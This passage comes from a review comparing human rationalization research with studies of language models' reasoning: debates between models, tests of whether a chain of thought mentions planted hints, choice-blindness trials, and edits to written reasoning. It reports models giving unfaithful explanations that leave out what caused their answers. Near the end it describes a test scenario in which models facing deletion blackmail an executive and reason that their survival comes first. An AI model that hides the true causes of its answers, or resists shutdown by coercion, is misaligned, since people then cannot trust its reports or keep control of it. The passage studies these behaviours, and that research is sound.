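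One motion was that the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement was regrettable. In the survey, debaters estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Accurate answers gave the debaters a better chance of winning a cash prize. They also estimated the chance that the side proposing the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms, and divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

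Before anyone had spoken, the two sides already differed by 7 percentage points on the facts and by 6 on who would win in the other rooms, each leaning toward its own case. Their donations hardly differed. After an hour's debate, the gaps were 5 and 8 points, and neither change was statistically reliable. The gap on the facts was still about 80% as large at the end of the qualifying rounds the next day.

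These effects are modest, about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies, which Schwardmann and colleagues put at 0.87 standard deviations. In one of those studies, pairs of people bargained over a fictitious lawsuit. Pairs who learned their sides before reading the evidence disagreed much more about a fair settlement than pairs who learned them afterwards, so knowing one's side evidently changes how one reads the evidence. A later replication found an effect about half as large.

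### Lawyers and novices

Lawyers are supposed to argue for a client without letting this affect their own opinion. *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) used ten experiments with 3,104 participants to test whether people can do this.

In one experiment, novices read about Harrison, a finance director on trial for embezzlement, and learned for certain whether he was guilty. They then played his prosecutor or defence lawyer in a game. The role involved little more than pressing the space bar when a word appeared under his photograph, "GUILTY" for defenders and "INNOCENT" for prosecutors. Participants also read about good and bad things Harrison had done, such as carrying an old woman's groceries upstairs and stealing a bicycle, and rated how far each reflected his true self. Defenders rated the good deeds 7.2 on average and the bad ones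 4.8, while prosecutors rated them 5.9 and 6.4.

The role had an effect even when the experimenters warned people that it might bias them and told them to be accurate. It also had more effect than learning the rules alone. People who expected to play the prosecutor thought worse of Harrison than people who studied the prosecutor's rules but knew they would never play.

In each of two further experiments, 200 lawyers imagined that a chemical company had hired them to sue a former employee for publishing trade secrets, or that the employee had hired them to defend him. They never had to argue the case, but those defending him judged his character more favorably. In one experiment, the lawyers could win $200 for guessing correctly whether he had stolen the secrets, and the difference was smaller but did not disappear. Melnikoff and Strohminger found that advocacy also affected beliefs about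 guilt and punishment.

The published statistics allow a rough comparison with the debaters.

| People | What the researchers measured | Effect of the assigned side, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Beliefs about facts | 0.26 |
| Debaters | Expected winner in other rooms | 0.23 |
| Debaters | Donations to charity | 0.05 |
| Novices | Harrison's character | about 0.8 |
| Novices told to be accurate | Harrison's character | about 0.6 |
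| Lawyers | The employee's character | about 0.7 |
| Lawyers offered a prize | The employee's character | about 0.4 |

The larger numbers don't mean that lawyers are more biased than debaters. Whether stealing a bicycle reveals a man's true self is a vague question, so a person's role can influence the answer more than it could for a question about poll results.

Law students may not do much better on questions that have a correct answer. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, assigned them to sides in a classroom argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions favoured their own side, and it did not help to remind them that prediction calls for more neutrality than advocacy.

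### What advocacy reveals about the two theories

On Kurzban's account, a press secretary is more persuasive when sincere, so people who have to defend a position should come to believe it. The debaters did come to believe the side they were assigned. The judges gave higher scores to those whose opinions happened to match the side they drew, which suggests that believing their side helped them. But these debaters may also have known more arguments for that side, so their higher scores might not have been due to sincerity.

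Kurzban's account also predicts that paying people to be accurate won't correct such beliefs. When Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros, the gap on the facts did not shrink, and the gap on who would win appeared to shrink, but not reliably. This is a weak test, because even at the higher prize, bias cost the debaters only about 2 euros each on average compared with neutral adjudicators who answered the same questions.

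The argumentative theory offers another explanation for the same beliefs. A debater with 15 minutes to prepare looks mostly for arguments on her own side. If she then judges the motion by the arguments she can think of, without allowing for how she collected them, she will persuade herself. Schwardmann and colleagues found that this explains part of the effect. The reasons she found to persuade an audience came after her side was settled but before she formed her belief, and they helped to produce it.

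After an hour of opposing arguments, debaters could list more arguments for the other side, but the two sides remained about as far apart. If listeners are fair, the two sides should have moved closer together. Mercier and Sperber could reply that the debaters were still trying to win, whereas their theory predicts that people converge when they share an interest in the truth. Left-leaning and right-leaning debaters did converge on the facts, differing by almost 5 points before the debates and by little more than 1 afterwards. This supports Mercier and Sperber, because many debaters were arguing against their own politics and so had no political side to defend.

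The novices who only had to press a space bar are harder to explain with the argumentative theory, because they had no need to look for arguments. Their role may have changed their opinion of Harrison directly, as Kurzban would expect. But they also stood to win $10 by doing well for one side, and people may think better of a man when they profit by helping him. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, propose a more general mechanism, in which people adjust their view of the evidence, partly without noticing, until it forms a coherent story. A role could bias that story toward one side even if the mechanism evolved for reasons unrelated to persuasion or reputation.

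### Debates between language models

Mercier and Sperber expect people who disagree to reason better together than alone. In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, Pecher (2026) tested whether this is also true of language models. Four models of very different sizes answered 100 multiple-choice questions. Many of the questions invite common misconceptions, such as one about what happens to people who swallow chewing gum. Each model then criticised the other three models' answers and revised its own, for four rounds.

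The mixed group improved, and its members' scores moved closer together. Pecher removed parts of the procedure to find out why. The overall improvement largely disappeared when the criticism was irrelevant, when each model revised its answers alone, or when the instructions told the models not to revise. It also disappeared when all four participants were copies of one model, whatever its size. Copies share most of their mistakes, so they can correct little in each other's answers, just as people who already agree gain little from discussion.

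In a separate test, eight fixed critics of various sizes questioned one model at a time. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 that Pecher tested rose from 51 correct answers to 78 in three rounds, while the largest rose only from 72 to 74. Criticism helped the weaker Gemma model much more, but a still weaker model, Llama 3 with a billion parameters, improved only from 10 to 22.

Models can thus gain from debate, but less dependably than Moshman and Geil's students, who would mostly have failed alone but usually succeeded together. When Pecher put four different small models together, their performance got worse. Larger models generally did better together, though some lost marks by putting their answers in the wrong format. Wrong majorities sometimes led a model that had been right into error, and on questions that depended on remembering an exact quotation, the models did not address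 one another's points. In a few runs, one model's messages led the whole group to accept that another participant was a copy of that model, although the debate record named the participant correctly.

Argument may also account for less of the gain than it appears to. Pecher did not compare debate with a vote among the models' first answers, which would also pool what they know. In some other tests that Pecher reviews, debate did not reliably beat asking one model the same question several times and taking its most common answer.

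Pecher also looked for the difference between lazy speakers and demanding listeners by marking the arguments on ten of the questions by hand. According to the dissertation, models in the debate gave 18 more correct answers out of 200 than models revising alone. But the figures for the individual models add up to only 16, and two of those come from first answers, given before any debate. The largest model did worse in the debate than alone. With so few questions and no tests of statistical significance, the difference could easily be due to chance.

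Even a larger difference would not have shown that models judge others' arguments more strictly than their own. Models in a debate see more information than models working alone, and Pecher instructed every critic to point out errors, so some of the critics' strictness came from the instructions. A closer test would follow Trouche and colleagues' method by showing a model its own argument under another model's name and checking whether it then rejects more of its wrong answers than its right ones.

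## Language models given a cause they may not mention

Nisbett and Wilson gave people a cause, such as the position of a pair of stockings, and checked whether they named it. Researchers can run this test more cleanly on a language model because they can ask it the same question with and without the cause. They need only the model's written output, so they can also test models whose inner workings a company keeps secret.

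### Planting a hint

The planted cause is usually a hint in the prompt that favours one answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe the procedure in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, notes the model's answer, and asks again with an added sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option the model did not choose before. If the model still doesn't choose C, she sets the question aside. If it now chooses C, she checks whether its chain of thought mentions the professor. Researchers usually count the chain of thought as faithful if it does and unfaithful if it doesn't.

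Suppose a model answers 200 questions, and the hint moves 60 of its answers to the suggested option. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 15 of those 60 cases, the rate is 15/60, or 25%. The other 140 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on those answers.

Some of the 60 answers might have changed without the hint, since a model's answers often vary a little between attempts. If asking again without the hint would have moved 6 answers to the same option, the hint caused only about 54 of the changes. If none of those 6 mentioned the hint, the corrected rate of mentioning it is 15/54, or about 28%. Even with this uncertainty, the test improves on the stocking experiment, which could not show which shoppers the position had influenced.

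*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment of this kind that also used position. Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same place. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that place, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasoning for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, but the explanations never mentioned the arrangement.

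Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave six kinds of hint to models trained to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

### Twelve models in 2026

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. They changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases.

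The table shows the results for five kinds of hint. It also includes a second count, which combines a search for telltale phrases with the verdicts of three other judge models.

| What the hint appealed to | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information obtained unethically | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| The way the answer would be graded | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
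| Someone's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Consistency with an earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |

Each hint appeared in 5,976 runs, so the unethical hint changed the answer more than half the time and the appeal to consistency only about one time in nine. How often a hint changes the answer is therefore separate from how often models mention it.

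Whether a model acknowledges a hint can also depend on whether the hint helps. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the hints that misled it but fewer than 2% of those that helped. A test that uses only misleading hints, as Young's did, could therefore overstate how often a model acknowledges hints in general.

A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers they then wrote for the user. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may just be leaving out detail, since a final answer is normally a short summary. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

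### What counts as a mention

The two counts in the table come from the same text. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to all 10,276 cases. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found a mention of the hint in 74.4% of them. The figure rose to 82.6% when the panel also judged the cases that the search had missed. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the lowest figure, 69.7%, because it counted only cases where the chain of thought treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

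The methods disagreed most about opinions. In 883 of those 2,034 cases, the search and panel found the chain of thought faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened in two. They agreed on 56.5% of the cases, compared with the roughly 54% expected by chance given how often each found a chain of thought faithful.

Suppose a chain of thought begins by noting that the professor favours C, works through the question, and ends by remarking that the result matches the professor's view. A phrase search counts this as a mention. But the professor's opinion moved the answer to C, so the text falsely implies that the model got there independently. The shoppers similarly denied that position could have affected them. The stricter question put to Claude Sonnet 4 is better for finding out what produced the answer, although a judge model can answer it wrongly. When Zaman and Srivastava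 checked a different judge model against their own reading, it agreed with them 80% of the time.

The choice of method also changes which models look best.

| Model | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
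| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B comes first by one counting method and seventh by the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test, 59% in Chua and Evans's, and 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's. The prompts and model versions also differed, so the counting method doesn't explain the whole spread. But because the method affects the rate, rates from different studies can't safely be compared.

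### Asking the question both ways round

Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalization without planting a hint. They gave models a comparison question and its reverse in separate conversations. For example, a model might get "Is the Loire longer than the Rhône?" in one and "Is the Rhône longer than the Loire?" in the other. One answer should be yes and the other no, but models sometimes gave the same answer to both and justified it each time.

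A pair of contradictory answers about which of two rivers is longer shows that one answer is wrong and that the model can produce reasons for either side. It doesn't show that the answer came before the reasons, because a model that recalls river lengths unreliably might use different lengths in each conversation and reason correctly from both. Rationalization becomes more likely if the mistakes follow a pattern across many pairs. If the model tends to answer "yes" whichever river comes first, and the lengths it cites shift to fit, the wording of the question is probably influencing its answers without being mentioned in its reasoning.

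The same paper reports cases in which the text alone shows that the written reasoning is incomplete. Barez and colleagues illustrate one kind with a triangle whose longest side is 13. A model wrongly calculates the side as 16, then uses 13 in the next step without comment and gets the right perimeter. The written steps would have led to a different answer, so some computation outside them must have supplied the 13.

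The unmentioned cause can also be a model's training. Howe and Carroll found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) that training can give a model a preference that its reasoning then justifies.

### What a missing mention shows

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought alone cannot explain why a model gave its answer. They think a faithful explanation must contain steps that the answer depends on and disclose every critical cause. Suppose a prompt asks for the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, but includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may write out the addition but copy 32 from the prompt into its last step without mentioning the source, in which case the addition didn't produce its answer.

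They expect such gaps to persist because a model carries out many computations at once, while its text can present only one line of argument. They also think researchers take the problem too lightly. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and 217 of them relied on the written reasoning as a true account of the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

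Zaman and Srivastava use the same observation about parallel computation to defend the chain of thought. If the text has to compress what the model does, it will leave out some causes, but it can still be accurate about the ones it includes. When they repeated the hint test on three small models, it classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful in every setting. Other tests, which interfere with the reasoning itself, classed many of the same chains of thought as faithful.

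They then asked whether the hint would turn up if a model answered the same question many times. They collected 128 responses to each question and kept those that followed the hint. If *n* responses followed it and *c* of these mentioned it, the chance of finding at least one mention among *k* of them is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* responses from *n*. If 10 responses follow the hint and 2 mention it, the chance is 20% with one response and 78% with five.

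When the hint was a professor's opinion, this figure rose to nearly 90% with sixteen responses from Google's small Gemma model but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. Extra responses made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares marking an option. Zaman and Srivastava infer that models often fail to mention the professor because their explanations are incomplete.

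That inference is generous, because if each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, about 90% of batches of sixteen would contain a mention, and a user normally reads one response. Lack of space is also a doubtful explanation, because Young notes that the unfaithful chains of thought in Chen and colleagues' experiment were longer than the faithful ones.

Zaman and Srivastava make a better argument, that a hint can work through reasoning that never mentions it. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to recall only the facts that favour C, and those facts then lead it to C. This is the chain Z → X → Y, with the hint as part of Z, so the reasoning did produce the answer. Using a statistical method that separates direct from indirect influence, they found that chains of thought that never mentioned a hint could still carry part of its effect. This resembles the case of the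 debaters who were assigned a side and then talked themselves into it.

When a model's explanation doesn't mention a hint that affected its answer, the explanation leaves out a cause, but the reasons it gives may also have affected the answer. It is easier to judge whether those reasons support the answer than whether they influenced it. Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so any reasoning that ended at the hinted option contained a mistake or a false premise, except in the occasional case where the answer key was wrong. A knowledgeable reader could find the flaw without knowing about the hint.

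A model's failure to mention a hint doesn't show that it is hiding something. To report how much the hint affected its answer, the model would need to know how it would have answered without it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. On a log-odds scale, including the person's race and gender shifted the responses of a small Qwen model by 1.34 on average and those of GPT-4.1 by 3.85. When asked to answer as they would have if they had not known the person's race and gender, the models moved even further from the responses they gave when they really didn't know, to average distances of 5.46 and 9.24.

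Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount dangerous where people rely on the reasoning. They argue that the human tendency to rationalize doesn't excuse it, because in critical jobs other people can check a person's account against documents, whereas users often trust a model's reasoning without checking it. Training can also teach a model to keep its objectives out of its text. Both sides want other evidence alongside the chain of thought, and they differ mainly over how much to trust the chain of thought without that evidence.

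### Telling a model that it chose the other one

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested fifteen language models using a method similar to psychology experiments that secretly swap people's choices. Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot responses, chose the better one in each pair and explained why. The experimenter then replied as though the model had chosen the other response, and asked what made that one stronger.

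Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in between 4.1% and 33.0%. In one trial, DeepSeek-V3 at first preferred response B, saying it steered the discussion toward practical steps, and called A unhelpful and repetitive. When told it had preferred A, it praised A for addressing the request directly and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent. Its reasons changed to suit the conclusion it was given, as we would expect if the conclusion produced them. But the experimenter had also asked it to argue for A, so it may have just complied, as some people did with swapped photographs.

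Most of the models did much better than people. When Wu secretly swapped the choices of 50 human participants doing the same kind of task, they noticed only 9% of the swaps. But a model can reread its earlier choice and reasons in the conversation. When Wu kept the choice and removed the reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. The largest rise was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Even without their reasons, six models still nearly always objected.

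A model that objected to a false claim could still abandon its choice. In another condition, the experimenter described the choice correctly but called the other response much better and told the model to reconsider. The thirteen models that received this version properly gave way at a median rate of 91.4%. Giving way like this isn't choice blindness, since a model can change its answer while knowing what it first said.

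### An answer labelled as one's own

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied what a model does when it sees its earlier answer. Their main subject, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model, and then answered again. The experimenters sometimes left its first answer visible and sometimes replaced it with "xx".

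The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. The model was not just copying, because when experimenters replaced its correct answer with a wrong one in an easier task, it abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time.

The attachment disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer had come from a different model. It then changed its answer 33.2% of the time with that answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. Similarly, some people in a study by Trouche and colleagues rejected their own arguments when these were presented as a stranger's. Kumaran and colleagues measured only answers and confidence, so their experiment shows that a model can be more likely to keep an answer presented as its own, but not that ownership changes the reasons it would give.

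The model's bias also differed from myside bias in people. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence about two and a half times as much as the rules of probability justify, while supporting advice raised it by about the right amount.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to assume that models share human biases. It repeats four studies in which cues such as party endorsements had influenced people's political opinions. None of the ten models tested strongly matched the human pattern, although several gave too few usable answers for a full comparison.

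### Explaining a random draw

Language models allow an experiment that is impossible with people, because a model's choice can be random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a random draw often determines which one appears.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed two open-weight models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so each model's internal state was too, and any secret choice would have been the same every time. But when the models later had to reveal their choices, their answers spread across the ten options.

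In another version, a random draw selected an option and the choice stayed in the conversation. When asked later, the models favoured that option in about 99% of cases and gave reasons for it. If the draw had produced option 3 instead of option 8, the model would have explained option 3. The model was the same before the draw in either case, so no reason it gives can explain why it chose 8 rather than 3, though a reason might still explain why 8 was a likely choice in general.

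When the prompt gave the models both a secret choice and a reason for it, they later repeated that reason. An explanation can therefore reflect earlier information, but a reader can't tell from its fluency whether it does.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) found that models can report some of the causes of their choices. They used the same approach as Morris and colleagues' study of people choosing homes. They invented 100 characters, each choosing among a different kind of thing, such as condos or refrigerators, and gave each character random weights for five attributes. One character might strongly prefer low ceilings. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

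The models learned to choose much as the characters would. In separate conversations that included none of their choices, they then reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and those behind their actual choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, without this training, serve as the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's test of self-knowledge, because they share the trained models' general knowledge but not their new preferences. The weights they reported had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the trained models' actual weights.

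Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report their weights accurately for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Common sense about what people want may have shaped both the choices and the reports for these new characters, so the results are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than those for random weights.

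These figures approach those for people choosing homes, but the people had no training in giving accurate reports. Training on the choices may have taught the models both to act on a character's preferences and to describe them, without either ability depending on the other. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models observe themselves deciding. They also asked the models for the weights directly, whereas a hint test measures whether a model mentions the hint without being asked. A model that can report a cause on request may therefore still leave it out of its chain of thought.

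## Language models whose written reasoning is edited

An experimenter can replace a step in a language model's chain of thought and let the model continue from there, because the chain of thought is text that the model uses as it writes more. Nobody can do this with a person's train of thought. Fu and colleagues put random content into GPT-4's written steps, and other researchers have made smaller changes to find out which steps matter and on which problems.

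### Five edits to one calculation

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give a simple example. In an imaginary country, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. What percentage of the population owns at least four? The model's reasoning had four steps:

1. 30% of people own at least one television.
2. Of those, 24% own at least four.
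3. 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2%.
4. The answer is option D, 7.2%.

| Edit | What the experimenter does | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the text short | Removes steps 3 and 4 and asks for an answer at once | The model needed to write out the calculation | The model could already answer |
| Inserting a mistake | Changes 24% to 20% in step 2, removes the later steps and lets the model continue | The model probably used step 2 | The model ignored the mistake or corrected it |
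| Deleting a step | Removes step 1 | The step supplied something the model did not replace | The step was redundant, or the model worked it out again |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the steps | The exact wording mattered | The meaning was enough, or the model did not use the steps |
| Using filler | Replaces all the steps with dots | The model needed the words | The model did not need the words |

When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%. Since 6% wasn't an option, it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% is slightly closer. Its answer evidently depended on step 2.

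### Larger models and easier problems

Lanham and colleagues gave their main model, which had 175 billion parameters, eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain of thought short after each successive sentence and recorded how often the model's answer matched the one it gave after the full text. They scored each set by the area above the resulting curve, which is 0 if cutting the text never changes an answer. Algebra word problems scored 0.44 and easy school science questions 0.02. The sets ranked in nearly the same order when the researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning instead.

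On a set of logic questions, writing out the steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model's answers depended on the reasoning more than on all but one of the other sets. The reasoning changed answers there without making many more of them right. Filler dots did not improve accuracy on any set, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. These results are evidence against the idea that the text helps only by giving the model more time to compute, or by hiding information in its phrasing.

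Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes by checking how often the answer changed when the model wrote no reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, larger models also depended less on their written reasoning, and every model depended less on it when the sums were easier. Larger models probably depend less on it because they can more often answer straight away. But a model that can answer without written reasoning may still use it when it is there.

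Newer models often write much more than they need to. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports a test that asked for an answer at regular intervals during the reasoning. In 83% to 88% of cases, the answer stopped changing before the end, and in half of all cases it did so within the first 36% of the text. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models produced 41% to 52% of their text after first reaching their final answer, though this may include cases where a model dropped that answer and later returned to it.

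The early part of such a text may well have produced the answer. The rest could be checking that would have changed the answer if it had found a mistake, as the neurologist's examination might have changed her diagnosis. But the checking often fails. In *Concise-9B*, about 59% of the reasoning behind wrong answers also came after the answer had stopped changing.

### How difficulty changes the result

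Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether models depend more on their written reasoning when a problem is hard for them. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the final answer was wrong, they counted the model as having followed the error. The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

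| Model | Test | Correct answers without editing | Followed the inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| | MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 12.4% |
| | MMLU | 40.8% | 62.8% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 5.1% |
| | MMLU | 52.4% | 2.7% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 16.8% |

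Gemma followed errors about ten times as often on the hardest test as on the easiest. But Jia and Mu changed a number or an operation, such as plus to minus, on GSM8K, whereas they inserted false statements on the other tests. They therefore also tested Gemma with the two kinds of error swapped. False statements misled it on only 6.5% of attempts on GSM8K, while wrong numbers misled it on 64.5% of attempts on a set of multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard.

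In their statistical analysis of 28,584 attempts, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. The kind of error sometimes matters more than that share suggests. On the same multistep arithmetic problems, false statements in words misled Gemma 18.6% of the time, less than a third as often as wrong numbers did.

The best evidence that difficulty matters comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where the question format and the kinds of error were the same. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology, where it normally got 93% of questions right, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it normally got 36% right.

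Even this comparison has another possible explanation. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so many of Gemma's correct answers in college mathematics were probably lucky. Almost any disturbance might turn a lucky answer into a wrong one, whether or not the model used the step that changed. Jia and Mu did find that continuations that went wrong repeated more of the material found only in the inserted error than continuations that bypassed it, but on MMLU the figures were only about 4% and 2%. Inserting a harmless sentence at the same point would show how many answers change even without an error.

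The scoring software also exaggerated the gap between the tests by marking some correct answers as wrong. Two people checked a random sample of 60 of Gemma's continuations and found that it had followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found that it had done so in 15% of the MMLU cases and 0% of the GSM8K cases, so the order of the tests stayed the same.

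The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B show that training, as well as difficulty, affects how often a model follows errors. The model got only a fifth of the BIG-Bench Hard questions right, yet it followed far fewer errors there than the other two models did. It was trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained to reason at length, and may have learned to check its steps.

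### Ignoring an error or correcting it

Suppose the second step of the television problem is edited to 20%, and the model continues with "0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%". It may have ignored step 2, or it may have read its reasoning carefully, compared step 2 with the question, and gone back to the right figure.

Jia and Mu had another language model sort the continuations that reached the right answer into these two groups. It classed between 4.0% and 89.2% of them as ignoring the error, depending on how they worded its instructions. Two human annotators, who counted a correction only if it was visible in the text, agreed on 97.4% of a sample of 500 continuations. Their agreement shows that the rule is clear, but not what a model did when it used the right number without a visible correction.

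Large models often point out an error in the reasoning they are given and correct it. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the opening steps of worked solutions to school arithmetic problems, with or without a calculation error. The error cut the accuracy of Ministral 3B, a small model, by 58 percentage points and that of GPT 5.2 by 7. It did not lower the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. One solution included the false step $40 − $7 = $89. Gemini 3 Flash labeled this a typo, used $33 and got the right total. Deleting steps lowered accuracy by only about 2 points on average.

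Correction can't explain what Lanham and colleagues found when they compared model sizes, because that test removed the reasoning instead of putting a mistake in it. But correction does make a strong model's resistance to errors poor evidence that its written reasoning has no effect on its answer.

A changed answer can also be misleading, because the model may not have adopted the inserted error. Aravindan and Kejriwal asked Ministral 8B about someone who does five more squats each day, and added a remark that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. The model reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase itself grew, and answered 60 instead of 45 without adopting the false sum.

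### Text the model would not have written

The last line of many worked solutions states the answer, as step 4 does in the television problem. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows that models may just copy this line. Errors in the last third of a solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points when the solution ended with its answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer, models with about 7 billion parameters nearly always got the question wrong. A model with 14 billion parameters followed the wrong answer 30% of the time, and one with 32 billion only about 1%.

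Jia and Mu avoid most of this problem by deleting everything after the error. However, one of their false statements asserts that a wrong option is correct. It misled Gemma on 31.0% of attempts on MMLU, compared with 8.5% for a statement that contradicts a factual premise. Models may therefore be copying an answer in some of the cases that Jia and Mu count as following the reasoning.

An artificial edit can also have less effect than a similar sentence the model writes itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a fictional scenario in which a model learns from company emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The tested models sometimes decided to blackmail him. Inserting a handwritten sentence of doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning did little to change how often they did so. Sentences with a similar meaning had much larger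 effects when the model itself produced them at that point. To obtain these, the researchers had the model continue its reasoning many times and picked suitable continuations.

Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning often failed to remove the idea, because it reappeared later. Macar and colleagues therefore compared the original reasoning with continuations in which the idea never came back. Removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" made almost no difference to whether the models chose blackmail, so this stated reason appears to have had little influence on their choice. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

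Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, changed the model's activations instead of editing its text. Their problems consist of invented facts that the model must follow from one made-up name to the next. They ran the model on a version in which one step led to a different name, recorded its activations at that step, and substituted them into the original run. If the model used the step, it should give the answer that follows from the other name.

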